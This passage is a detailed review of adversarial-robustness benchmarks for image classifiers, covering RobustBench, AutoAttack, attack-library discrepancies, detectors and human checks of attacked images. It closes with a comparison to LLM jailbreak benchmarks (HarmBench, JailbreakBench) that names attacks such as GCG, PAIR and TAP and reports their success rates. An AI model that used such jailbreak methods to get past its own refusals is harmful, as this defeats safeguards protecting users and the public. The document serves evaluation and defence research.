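Old tables remain online too. AutoAttack's CIFAR-10 list still has a 65.88% model in first place, nearly eight points below RobustBench's leader. A notice above the list refers readers to RobustBench. The MNIST list has no such notice, and RobustBench has no MNIST track to replace it. The introduction to these lists still says the developers plan to add new models as they appear.

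Finally, AutoAttack can fall behind newer attacks even when its code runs perfectly. If someone runs a stronger attack on only a few entries, those entries lose points that others might also lose under the same attack. As a small example, the leaderboard lists a MALT result for one CIFAR-100 network but none for the network above it.

### A cropping fix that changed first place

In May 2022, RobustBench's maintainers corrected a mistake in how they tested ImageNet models on common corruptions. The test images come from a set called ImageNet-C and are already 224 by 224 pixels, the size most of the models expect. But the software enlarged each image to 256 by 256 and then cropped it to the central 224 by 224.

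The models therefore saw only the central 196 by 196 pixels of each image, 77% of its area, slightly enlarged. Enlarging an image also blends neighbouring pixels, which could soften fine noise and so change the damage the test was meant to measure. When the maintainers removed the step, the top two models swapped places.

Nobody had retrained either model. The README reports the swap and links to a discussion of the fault, but doesn't name the two models or give their old scores, so readers can't tell from it how large the error was. The error could have been small, since the third and fourth models are only 0.38 points apart in a later copy of the table.

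Correcting this track took fairly little compute because a corruption test needs just one forward pass per image. Correcting a similar mistake in an adversarial track would mean attacking every model again, with thousands of passes per image. Maintainers would then have a strong incentive to correct only the entries that seemed most affected, which would leave scores from two different tests in one ranking.

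### One attack, several implementations

If AutoAttack's own code stopped working, its users could switch to another library that includes the same attacks. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested how far such copies can be trusted. They ran 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks. The code came from the attacks' original authors and six libraries: AdvLib, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART, Torchattacks and DeepRobust. (They give a total of 815 experiments, but the counts they list for the two datasets add up to 650.)

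The nine target models, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, included undefended and adversarially trained networks, one with a certified defence, and the defence by Xiao and colleagues. Every attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, about a fifth of what AutoAttack uses on an image that withstands all its attacks. Once an attack reached this limit, the benchmark returned the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack could make no more progress. The benchmark also saved the best adversarial example found, because some libraries return only the last one.

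#### How the optimality score works

Cinà and colleagues wanted a score that didn't depend on a single budget such as 8/255. For each image, they recorded the smallest change with which an attack fooled the model. They used these results to plot robust accuracy against the budget, giving a curve that falls faster for a better attack. They then built a reference curve from the smallest successful change by any of the attacks on each image.

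Let $A$ be the area under one attack's curve and $A^*$ the area under the reference curve. Let $\rho$ be the model's clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. The attack's optimality on that model is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

Suppose a model classifies two test images correctly, and the smallest known changes that fool it have sizes 4 and 10, in units of 1/255. Then $\rho$ is 1, $\varepsilon_0$ is 10, and the reference area is 7, because accuracy is 100% up to a budget of 4 and 50% from there to 10. Another attack needs changes of 6 and 12. Its area up to 10 is 8, so its optimality is $(10-8)/(10-7)$, or 67%. An attack that matched the smallest known change on every image would score 100%, and one that never succeeded within $\varepsilon_0$ would score zero. The attack's overall score is its average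 optimality over the models.

The reference is limited by the attacks in the test, so a smaller change could exist even if an attack reached 100%. No attack reached 100% overall, which supports combining several.

#### Why APGD did well in one library and badly in another

APGD, the attack with self-adjusting steps that makes up half of AutoAttack, produced the most striking differences. These are its scores in the untargeted version:

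| Test | Original code | AdvLib | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 97.5% | Similar | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_1$ | 90.9% | Similar | About 26% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 39.1% | 97.0% | – |
| ImageNet, $\ell_2$ | 36.2% | 95.9% | – |

(The $\ell_1$ norm limits the sum of all the pixel changes.) The 65-point loss in ART came from its default of starting APGD from five random points, while the other two versions start from one. APGD works at a fixed budget, so AttackBench had to run it at up to ten budgets to find the smallest change for each image. The cap allows about 200 passes per budget with one start, but a failed attempt with five starts could take 1,000, so the search might end after two budgets, long before it reached the small ones.

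That makes the 26% a poor predictor of how ART's version would do in a leaderboard test. At a single perturbation budget of 8/255 with no cap on passes, extra starts would make the attack slower but shouldn't make it weaker. The low score shows that a harmless-looking default can ruin a comparison that limits every attack to the same number of passes.

The ImageNet gap deserves more attention because RobustBench uses the original code, which was the weaker version there. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used the DLR loss. This difference may explain part of the gap, but the same two versions scored about equally on CIFAR-10, so it seems unlikely to account for all 58 points.

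Subtracting anything like that from RobustBench's ImageNet scores would be wrong, because optimality covers a range of budgets and AutoAttack doesn't rely on untargeted APGD alone. A maintainer could settle the question by running both versions on one listed model at 4/255, with the same loss and number of steps, and comparing the results image by image.

Other faults were easier to recognise. Torchattacks' version of DeepFool, an older attack, and Foolbox's version of a newer attack both crashed on some batches. Some versions of FAB wasted part of their allowance by computing two gradients separately when one backward pass would have been enough. Torchattacks' APGD matched the original when tested one image at a time, but not in the main test, which used batches of 128.

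The best versions usually came from AdvLib, Foolbox or the original authors, while those in ART, CleverHans and DeepRobust performed well less consistently. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarise these results without new experiments and warn that libraries often rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code. They credit the 90.9% to AdvLib, whereas the first paper credits it to the original code. Leaderboard maintainers who replaced AutoAttack with another library's copy would need to check that copy against the original code before publishing scores.

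### How to test a successor

Maintainers may eventually want to replace the suite itself. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) offers a useful example, although it concerns a different kind of attacker, who may change only a few pixels, say 20 in a CIFAR-10 image, but may give them any colour. The standard test for this threat model is sparse-AutoAttack, a separate suite built on the same idea as AutoAttack. It combines two gradient attacks with a gradient-free random search.

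The paper proposes a single attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), to do the work of all three. Gradients describe the effect of very small changes, so they predict the effect of recolouring a whole pixel badly. On nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was only 0.10 to 0.28 at one stage of the search. GRS therefore uses gradients to suggest changes and the model's real output to decide whether to keep them:

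1. GRS starts with random colours at $k$ random pixels, where $k$ is the number the attacker may change.
2. It scores every other pixel by how much the gradient predicts that recolouring it would help, and draws some at random, favouring high scores. It also draws the same number of already changed pixels to restore, favouring those that seem to help least.
3. It sets each colour channel of the new pixels to its minimum or maximum, whichever the gradient favours.
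4. It keeps the swap only if the correct class's lead over the other classes shrinks. Otherwise it tries different pixels and doesn't repeat a suggestion until a swap succeeds or it runs short of pixels.

In step 2, GRS draws each pixel with probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $z$ is the pixel's score in standard deviations above the average. When GRS adds pixels, $T$ is 4, so a pixel four standard deviations above average is only 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. With $T=1$ it would be 55 times as likely, and the search would keep returning to a few pixels whose predicted benefit may be wrong. Step 4 matters most. When GRS accepted every swap instead, 9 to 29 more images in every hundred survived the attack, depending on the model.

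#### Paired results

The comparison used 18 main settings, each a combination of a model and a number of pixels. In each setting, the paper applied McNemar's test, described earlier for comparing models, to the images that only one of the two attacks broke. GRS was significantly stronger in eight settings and weaker in one, with no significant difference in the other nine. Five settings show the range of results, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

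| Model and pixels changed | Accuracy under the suite | Under GRS | Broken only by GRS | Broken only by the suite | Under both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network by Gowal and colleagues, 20 | 6.3% | 4.6% | 49 | 15 | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10 network by Sehwag and colleagues, trained for $\ell_2$, 20 | 4.7% | 6.4% | 15 | 50 | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10 network trained against sparse attacks, 20 | 61.3% | 58.0% | 100 | 33 | 56.3% |
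| ImageNet transformer (XCiT-S12), 50 | 28.4% | 26.4% | 50 | 30 | 23.4% |
| Undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, 50 | 2.6% | 3.3% | 6 | 13 | 2.0% |

The paper doesn't mention a correction for running 18 tests, and at the 5% level about one would look significant by chance even if the attacks were equally strong. Dividing the threshold by 18 is a strict way to allow for this. Six of the eight wins and the one loss would still pass, based on the published counts, so the main finding holds.

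The comparison is more convincing because the researchers chose the attack's settings on one set of images and tested it on others, ran the older attacks from their official code, and rechecked that every successful image fooled the model and stayed within the pixel limit. GRS needs the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes for an image that withstands it, while the suite needs up to 70,000. When an earlier version of GRS ran for nearly as long as the suite, it was stronger in eight of the 13 CIFAR-10 settings and weaker in one.

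The researchers ran the final version of GRS on CIFAR-10 with only one random seed. Some of the models they used to choose its settings also appear in the final test, though with different images. They promise to release their code and the result for every image, but outsiders can't fully repeat the comparison until they do.

Replacing the old suite would still be the wrong decision for a leaderboard. It would raise the published accuracy of the second model in the table from 4.7% to 6.4%, although we already know from the old attacks that 6.4% is too high. Running both GRS and the old suite gives the lowest accuracy in every row. The extra computation could be modest if GRS ran first, because the older attacks would then run only on the images where GRS had failed.

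An attack proposed to replace AutoAttack on RobustBench's own tracks would need the same kind of test on models from the leaderboard. Testing it on conventional networks would show little, so the test should include the models by Kang and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues, and the MeanSparse models, whose robustness AutoAttack is known to have overstated. The developers should not tune the new attack on these models before the test.

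In May 2022, RobustBench's maintainers added results on a second set of corrupted ImageNet images, partly because models might have become fitted to the first, but they kept ranking models by the first set. Results from a new attack should eventually affect the ranking, because each success proves that an old score was too high. The maintainers could show these results in a separate column until they had run the attack on every entry with available weights, and only then use them in the ranking.

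### Handing the work over

A good handover lets a newcomer show that the software still gives the right answers without asking the people who wrote it. The outgoing maintainers should first freeze the code under a version number that is never reused, and record which versions of Python, PyTorch, torchvision and the GPU software it runs on. Storing the whole working environment as one file is safer still, because old packages can disappear from public indexes. Every score on the leaderboard should then be labelled with the version of the code that produced it.

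#### Reference outputs and regression tests

Next, they save reference outputs for a few models that would expose different faults. The scores below are already public, and at least one of the two projects offers the weights for each model.

| Reference model | Score to reproduce | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended CIFAR-10 network | 0.00% | Attacks that don't run at all |
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% | A general loss of strength on conventional networks |
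| Zhang and Wang | 36.64% | A broken targeted attack, since APGD on cross-entropy alone gives 64.42% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 18.50% | A broken Square Attack, since the best gradient attack alone gives 32.34% |
| Salman and colleagues, ResNet-18 on ImageNet | 25.32% | Wrong resizing or cropping |

The maintainers should save the result of each attack on each image, not just the total score, because two errors can cancel out in the total. They should also save the altered images, which take up about 120 megabytes at full precision for a CIFAR-10 model. Anyone can then confirm the successful attacks years later by running the saved images through the model, even if the attack code no longer works.

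AttackBench is a good example of how to store such results. Cinà and colleagues identify each test image by a digital fingerprint, which reveals any change to the dataset or its order, and save the distance that each attack found. They can therefore add a new attack without rerunning the old ones. But a better attack lowers the reference curve, which can reduce every older attack's optimality score, so those scores need a date or version too.

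A regression test repeats a known calculation after each change to the software and compares the answers. RobustBench's automatic tests cover only clean accuracy. The README's 50-image example would be a quick addition, as it took 17 seconds and has known results for both of its attacks. The full reference runs are slower and can wait until somebody changes the attack or a major package. Since a new random seed hardly changes an AutoAttack score, a difference of more than about 0.05 points on CIFAR-10, or five images, would need an explanation.

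#### Re-scoring old entries

If the maintainers find a mistake in the test, such as the unnecessary cropping, they have to discard the affected results and test every model again. If they add a stronger attack, they only need to run it on the images that survived the earlier attacks, which for the CIFAR-10 leader means 7,371 of the 10,000. They can do this only if they have kept the result for each image.

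Repeating the full suite on the 94 defended CIFAR-10 entries in the copy of the leaderboard from around 2024 would take about 1,100 hours, or 46 days, on one graphics card. This is a rough estimate that assumes 11.8 hours per model, the time for a WideResNet-28-10. Larger networks would take longer, and newer hardware would take less time. Entries without available weights should keep their old score and version number and be marked as not re-tested.

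The maintainers should publish the old and new scores together and explain what changed. In the May 2022 case, one extra line naming the two models and giving both pairs of scores would have shown readers how much the cropping affected the scores.

#### Named maintainers

At least two people should have access to the code, the stored weights, the website, the PyPI package and the project's email account. Ecosyste.ms lists two accounts as RobustBench's active maintainers. One of them, fra31, also hosts AutoAttack, so both projects would be affected if that person stopped working on them. According to Scorecard, though, reviewers approved seven of ten recent changes to AutoAttack, so at least one other person has probably read parts of the code.

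Before the old team leaves, a new maintainer should install the frozen version on a different machine, reproduce the reference outputs, and process one new model and one outside attack from start to finish. This would expose a missing password or an undocumented step while somebody can still fix it. The website should list the people responsible and the date they last ran the tests.

If nobody takes over, the last maintainers should say so at the top of every table and stop accepting submissions. AutoAttack's September 2021 notice did most of this for the CIFAR tables, stating that updates had ended and where to find current results.

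## Judging what a score says about robustness outside the benchmark

Good code and thorough attacks can bring a score close to a model's true robust accuracy under the stated threat model, and RobustBench scores usually seem to be that close for conventional adversarially trained networks. But even an accurate score may not predict how a model will cope with other kinds of change, other images or other attackers. Few people who deploy an image classifier work with photographs 32 pixels wide or face attackers who change each pixel by no more than 8/255.

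### A detector that catches AutoAttack

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) that the benchmark is a poor guide to robustness in practice. They claim that AutoAttack's changes to images, of up to 8/255 per pixel, are so strong that a simple program can detect them, and that results on CIFAR-10's small images don't carry over to larger ones.

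Their detector measures how much of an image consists of broad, smooth areas and how much of fine texture. For a colour channel $X$ of $N$ by $N$ pixels, it computes the Fourier transform

$$\mathcal{F}(X)(l,k)=\sum_{n,m=0}^{N-1} e^{-2\pi i\,(lm+kn)/N}\,X(m,n)$$

and keeps only the size of each coefficient, which is the strength of one wave pattern in the image. Attacks leave marks among these coefficients that are hard to find in the pixels themselves. A standard classifier, either logistic regression or a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), then learns to separate attacked images from ordinary ones. One version of the detector uses only the image, and another also uses values from inside the network under attack.

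The network was a WideResNet-28-10 trained without adversarial examples. Lorenz and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, versions of ImageNet shrunk to 32, 64 and 128 pixels, and photographs of celebrities sorted by hair colour. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and escaped the detector. These are the CIFAR-10 results with the random forest:

| Attack | Fools the network | Also escapes the image-only detector | Also escapes the detector that uses internal values |
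|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.27% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0.00% | 0.33% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.33% | 47.00% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 100% | 42.67% | 40.67% |

DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack both search for the smallest change that fools the network, which is tiny when the network is undefended. Most of AutoAttack searches for any adversarial example within the budget, whatever the size of the change. Lorenz and colleagues repeated the test with other budgets and still found AutoAttack easier to detect. But they didn't test an adversarially trained network, which takes much larger changes to fool, so the other two attacks would probably lose some of their advantage in evading detection on the models that RobustBench ranks.

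The success rates also leave out false alarms. The published detection scores imply that the image-only random forest flagged 23 ordinary CIFAR-10 images for every 300 attacked ones. If the test had equal numbers of both, as seems likely, the false alarm rate was about 8%. On ImageNet at 32 pixels, the same calculation gives 34%, which is too high for a service that screens users' pictures, and the detector still missed 11% of the attacked images.

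Under the white-box threat model that Croce and colleagues use, a classifier with a detector is a new model, and an attacker who knows about the detector can attack both parts together. If a detector uses a Fourier transform and logistic regression, both have usable gradients, so the attacker can add the detector's output to the loss. A random forest doesn't have usable gradients, but the attacker could train a smooth substitute for it. Two of the defences that Pintor and colleagues broke almost completely had detectors.

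Lorenz and colleagues measured how well AutoAttack performs against a detector it is not designed to evade. Their result is useful to someone who expects attackers to run standard tools without knowing about the detector. It is not evidence that RobustBench overstates or understates the robustness of the classifiers it ranks.

Their evidence on resolution also concerns detection. The image-only random forest missed 11% of AutoAttack's images at 32 pixels and 4.33% at 64 pixels. One likely reason is that a fixed limit per pixel value allows a larger total change in a larger image. If every value moves by 8/255, the $\ell_2$ length of the change is 1.7 at 32 pixels, 3.5 at 64 and 7.0 at 128. The detector also has more pixels to use. These results don't show whether the best training method on CIFAR-10 is also the best on larger images. Testing that would require comparing several robust models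 at each size. RobustBench has a separate ImageNet track, with half the budget per pixel value, so users with larger images can at least start from its scores.

### Whether people still see the same object

Lorenz and colleagues also suspected that AutoAttack alters images "beyond reasonable class boundaries", so that a picture of a horse might no longer show a horse. A detector can't settle this, because it may pick up a faint texture that wouldn't confuse anyone. If the suspicion is right, though, part of every robust accuracy score is wrong by definition. Croce and colleagues took their budgets from earlier papers. Those budgets were meant to keep the correct label the same for every allowed change.

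Bartoldson and colleagues checked this assumption using the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their 73.71% model. Three team members and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, each sorted the attacked images into the ten classes and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then did the same for the unaltered versions.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 images were invalid, making up 28% of the model's failures and 7% of the test set. For about 280 of these (39%), most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model. The others no longer showed any clear object.

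Bartoldson and colleagues estimate average human accuracy on the attacked test set at 90.46%, assuming that people would correctly classify the 7,371 images they were not shown. This is close to the ceiling of about 90% that their formula predicts for networks with unlimited training, and they take the agreement as a sign that both estimates are right. They conclude that no amount of training can bring the score to 100% at this attack budget.

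The conclusion is sound even if only a few dozen of the 727 images are invalid, because a model that classifies images as people do will get those images wrong. The height of the ceiling is much less certain. A human average of 90.46% means that people classified about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, that is 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, so people got at least a tenth of the unaltered images wrong. On these figures, the attack accounts for around six of the 9.5 points that people lost, and the blurriness of CIFAR-10 images accounts for most of the rest.

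Other features of the study could have biased the estimate in either direction. The participants were three of the researchers, who knew what the study was about. AutoAttack also generated its changes to fool the network, so the study doesn't measure people's accuracy on images changed to fool people, which could be lower than 90%.

Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from the test, which raises their model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The new score is probably too high, because AutoAttack stops working on an image as soon as it finds one adversarial example. If that example is invalid, another allowed change may well fool the model and leave the object recognisable, in which case the model isn't robust on that image and the image belongs in the test. A fair correction would need an attack that keeps searching for a valid example.

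The correction also barely changes the gap between the model and people, who score 16.8 points higher on all the images and 17.0 points higher on the valid ones. Most of the model's failures are real, because people recognised most of the attacked images that fooled it.

Invalid images matter more for the order of models near the top. The roughly 280 deceptive images account for 2.8 points, more than the gap between first and fourth place on CIFAR-10. On those images, RobustBench counts the original label as correct, so a model loses credit for agreeing with people. The effect should be smaller further down the table, because earlier work cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that images made on robust networks fool people more easily, while those made on ordinary networks fool people only when viewing time is short. Fort's claim that a model may be right to change its answer therefore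 applies mainly to the most robust models.

In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the attacks used in adversarial training can also create invalid images. A network trained at 8/255 would then learn to label some pictures "horse" even though they no longer show one. This may contribute to the loss of clean accuracy, though the researchers haven't measured how much.

### Other limits on the attacker

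RobustBench tests each model at one budget. Robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, so a score at 8/255 is also an upper bound at 12/255 or 16/255, but we can't tell from it how far below that bound the model would fall. Some entries weren't designed for this specific budget. For instance, a model by Ding and colleagues comes last among the defended CIFAR-10 models in the README, at 41.44%, but Croce and colleagues point out that its designers wanted a margin of safety suited to each image instead of robustness within one fixed radius.

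A change of norm is harder to reason about, because each limit allows some changes that the other forbids. On CIFAR-10, the $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 lets an attacker move a single pixel value by half of its full range, about 16 times as far as the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows. If the attacker instead changes every value equally, the $\ell_2$ limit allows each to move by only 2.3/255. A model can therefore do well under one limit and badly under the other.

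Talluri tested ten of RobustBench's $\ell_\infty$ models against several kinds of attack, including $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and spatial changes. The models' mean accuracy was 12.3 points lower than under $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone when averaged over the different kinds, and 23.5 points lower under the worst of them. The models were weakest against $\ell_1$ attacks, which can concentrate the change in a few pixels.

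It would be unwise to rely on the exact numbers. The paper's abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but its results section puts that gap at 11.2 points. The size of any such drop also depends on the budget for each norm, and there is no natural way to decide which $\ell_1$ budget is equivalent to 8/255. The direction of the result is still believable, and the few-pixel attacks described earlier support it.

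Talluri also summarises MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark in which Dai and colleagues ran nine attacks at 20 strengths each on 16 models. Under the worst combination, the models did worse than random guessing. The result shows that none of the 16 models withstands everything in that set of attacks. But every classifier does worse than random guessing if the strongest setting is strong enough, so readers would need the individual results to tell whether the models failed against mild attacks or only against extreme ones.

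### Fog, noise and new photographs

Most of the input changes a deployed classifier encounters are not caused by an attacker. In RobustBench's README, Croce and colleagues test four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with the heaviest of five levels of artificial fog. One is an ordinary network, and the other three are adversarially trained networks, one each from Engstrom and colleagues, Rice and colleagues, and Carmon and colleagues.

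| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy in heavy fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.00% | 74.4% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 87.03% | 49.25% | 38.8% |
| Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 53.42% | 22.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 59.53% | 31.1% |

The network with no adversarial robustness is the most accurate in fog, 36 points ahead of the next. Among the other three, the one with the lowest robust accuracy does best. With 1,000 images the sampling error is about 1.5 points, so chance can't explain these differences. A likely reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine texture, which the attack can easily alter, and to rely on broad areas of light and dark. Fog reduces the contrast between those areas.

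Fog is an unfavourable case. According to the README, adversarial training does help on average over all the types of corruption in CIFAR-10-C, the standard set of damaged CIFAR-10 images. Croce and colleagues found the same for the models in their collection, especially those trained for the $\ell_2$ norm. Models with higher robust accuracy also tended to be more accurate on damaged images and on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but uses photographs from another source. When they ran AutoAttack on these other images, the models that were more robust on CIFAR-10 were again more robust.

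Some of this agreement probably comes from general accuracy. Croce and colleagues note that models with higher robust accuracy often have higher clean accuracy, and a model that recognises more clean images will usually recognise more foggy or noisy ones. Testing whether robustness itself helps requires comparing models with similar clean accuracy or correcting for the difference.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) made such a correction in *Beyond Accuracy* by dividing each robustness score by the model's clean accuracy. They tested 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities. Across all the models, adversarial robustness had no significant correlation with robustness to corruptions (p = 0.84) or to unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as sketches and silhouettes (p = 0.15). Each p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least that strong if there were no true correlation.

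The correlation depended on which models Hesse and colleagues included. An earlier study had found a positive correlation, and with a similar set of models they also found one, of 0.65 for corruptions and 0.69 for unfamiliar pictures. The correlation was negative for convolutional networks (the family that includes WideResNets) trained on the usual version of ImageNet, but positive for transformers.

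Hesse and colleagues also compared adversarially trained models with ordinary versions of the same networks. Adversarial training improved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture, relative to clean accuracy, and made the models rely more on shape than on texture. They don't list robustness to corruptions among the gains. For somebody deciding whether to use adversarial training, this comparison is more relevant than the correlation over all 326 models, because the architecture stays the same. The correlation mostly reflects differences between ordinary models, almost none of which can withstand a strong attack.

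The adversarial score is weak evidence at best of how well a model handles weather or camera noise. RobustBench's corruption tracks are a better source, but their corruptions are artificial too, and Croce and colleagues warn that they may differ from those found in real images.

### Confidence, weak classes and privacy

A robust model can differ from an ordinary one in ways that its score doesn't measure. Croce and colleagues measured how well each CIFAR-10 model's confidence matched its accuracy. If a model is right on 80% of the images where its confidence is 60%, it is underconfident by 20 points. The average mismatch was 21% for the $\ell_\infty$ models and 4% for an ordinary network, and one model by Pang and colleagues reached 70%. Nearly all the robust models were underconfident. Dividing a model's logits by a suitable constant removes most of the mismatch without changing any of its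 answers, so a user who knows about the problem can easily fix it.

Hesse and colleagues found that, on ImageNet, adversarial training tended to make confidence less accurate across a broad set of models, but reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 0.27 to 0.09 on the few networks from an earlier study. Users should therefore measure calibration on their particular model.

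Low confidence can also indicate that an image shows none of the classes the model was trained to recognise. Croce and colleagues tested this with pictures of house numbers, textures and unfamiliar objects. Confidence was a less reliable signal in the $\ell_\infty$ models than in ordinary ones, but about as reliable in models trained for the $\ell_2$ norm.

A single percentage also averages over classes. The $\ell_\infty$ models are much less robust on deer than on most other classes, a weakness that the $\ell_2$ models don't share. More robust models generally have smaller differences between classes. One exception is the training method of Wang and colleagues (2020), which treats misclassified images differently and leaves larger differences than other methods that score around 57%. If one class matters more than the rest, as pedestrians might for a self-driving car, the robust accuracy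 on that class is more informative than the average.

Croce and colleagues found no strong link between robust accuracy and privacy. They tried to tell from each model's confidence whether a given image had been in its training data. Some robust models leaked more of this information than an ordinary network, and some leaked less. The amount leaked depended on how much better a model did on its training images than on new ones.

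### When nearly every model scores zero

AutoAttack is also poor at telling ordinary models apart, because it breaks almost all of them. Hesse and colleagues ran into this problem when they set out to combine their nine qualities into one score, measuring each quality by how many standard deviations a model was from the average.

Under AutoAttack, adversarial robustness averaged 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The few adversarially trained models still scored around 0.6 to 0.7, so far above the rest that robustness outweighed the other eight qualities in the combined ranking. Adversarially trained models took all of the top five places. Hesse and colleagues therefore used two weaker attacks, a single gradient step and ordinary PGD, and took the geometric mean of the two results. The average rose to 0.20 and the standard deviation to 0.11, which spread out the ordinary models' scores.

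The choice of measure made little difference to their other findings. Nearly all the comparisons between training methods came out the same under AutoAttack, and so did every statistically significant correlation. But the two measures ranked the models quite differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.64.

It isn't clear what the extra spread means. Suppose one ordinary model keeps 30% of its accuracy under the weak attacks and another keeps 10%, and AutoAttack reduces both to nearly zero. Neither is robust at that perturbation budget. The first may need a slightly larger change to its input before it fails, which would be a real advantage, or its gradients may only be less useful to a short attack. It is hard to tell which from the weak attacks.

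Another way to avoid the floor would be to keep a strong attack and measure the smallest change that fools each model. A model that typically fails at 1/255 is more robust than one that typically fails at 0.5/255, though both score zero at 8/255. This takes more computation, but it would avoid giving higher scores to models that withstand weak attacks only because their gradients are masked.

Users can give adversarial robustness less weight in the combined score, as Hesse and colleagues themselves suggest. A user who doesn't expect an attacker could reasonably give it no weight.

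### How realistic the attacker is

Critics object to norm-bounded tests because few real attackers would keep their changes within such a bound. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, rotate it or put a sticker over part of it. To fool a camera, an attacker has to change a physical object, and can't control individual pixel values because light and viewing angle keep changing. Croce and colleagues accept that attacks outside the laboratory usually differ a great deal from small norm-bounded changes, and say that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in deployment.

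They also identify cases where the threat model is realistic. The attacker must be able to submit the image as a digital file and must need it to look right to people. Their examples are attacks on ad blockers and on systems that detect copyrighted material. An advertiser, for example, wants visitors to see the advertisement as designed while the blocker fails to recognise it. Even so, 8/255 isn't a natural limit for such an attacker, who can make any change that viewers will tolerate.

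Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes "necessary but not sufficient". It is necessary against an attacker who knows the model and can edit the file. An attacker who may crop and rotate the image as well as change pixels slightly can still make every change that AutoAttack tries. Accuracy against this attacker therefore can't be higher than the robust accuracy on the leaderboard, so a low score rules a model out.

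The argument fails for attackers who lack one of these abilities. A person with a printed sticker can't make most of the changes that AutoAttack tries, so a model with a low score might still withstand stickers. Attackers who don't know the weights are also weaker, as the transfer attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network showed. A leaderboard score can underestimate robustness to attackers with less access and overestimate it for those with more freedom, and many real attackers have both less access and more freedom.

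Lorenz and colleagues worry that an overly strong benchmark could hold back methods that would help in practice. The worry is partly justified, because RobustBench has no track for testing whether a detector that needs little compute stops careless attackers. But weakening AutoAttack would bring back the inflated scores it was built to expose. It would be better to test detectors separately, against both attackers who know about them and attackers who don't, and to count the false alarms.

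Norm-bounded tests also have uses that don't depend on whether anyone would really change an image by 8/255. Croce and colleagues list research in which adversarially trained networks adapted better to new tasks, were easier to interpret, or helped to stabilise the training of image generators. The leaderboard score is still only an indirect guide to these benefits, because the model with the highest robust accuracy may not adapt best to a new task.

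In 2021 Croce and colleagues listed several possible new tracks, including changes to a few pixels, visible patches, several norms at once, and kinds of change not seen in training. The README from about August 2025 still describes a benchmark of $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and corruption robustness. Until there are more tracks, anyone with a particular use in mind has to test for it directly. This can be quick when no attacker is involved. The fog comparison took one forward pass per model on each of 1,000 images, and the network with the lowest robust accuracy did best.

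## Whether the same kind of leaderboard works for language models

Developers train chatbots and other language models to refuse harmful requests, such as one for a phishing email. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer, so a lower figure means a more robust model.

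A ranking of language models by this rate would look much like RobustBench, but five things RobustBench has are missing or much weaker for language models: a fixed limit on the attacker's changes, gradients that usually help the attack, a correct label for every image, copies of the models' weights, and an attack suite with preset settings.

### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Two benchmarks from 2024 were designed to standardise the test. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. Two months later, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public leaderboard whose website reuses RobustBench's code. Five of JailbreakBench's developers had also worked on RobustBench.

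| | RobustBench, CIFAR-10 | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 10,000 images | 510 harmful requests, 110 of them with an image | 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics |
| Limit on the input | 8/255 per pixel value | None in general | None on the prompt's length or content |
| Attacks | AutoAttack, plus accepted outside attacks | 18 methods | Any that researchers submit |
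| What decides success | The image's label | A language model trained as a judge, or a text match for copyrighted material | Llama 3 70B, a general language model, with a special prompt |
| Length of answer | One label | 512 tokens (words or parts of words) | 150 tokens |
| Ranking | Lowest accuracy found | Average success rate over the attacks | Success rate of each attack on each model or defence |

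Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of a model's answer could change the attack success rate by up to 30% under an older test, which searched answers for set phrases. Papers had used different lengths, so their results weren't comparable. HarmBench therefore fixed the length.

Mazeika and colleagues also used HarmBench to score R2D2, their own form of adversarial training. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on prompts that an attack called GCG kept updating. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against this model, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against two versions of Llama 2, the next most robust models. But R2D2 came third on the average over all attacks, behind both versions of Llama 2. It helped less against attacks that differ from GCG, such as PAIR and TAP. Image classifiers trained on one-step attacks had the same weakness to a greater degree.

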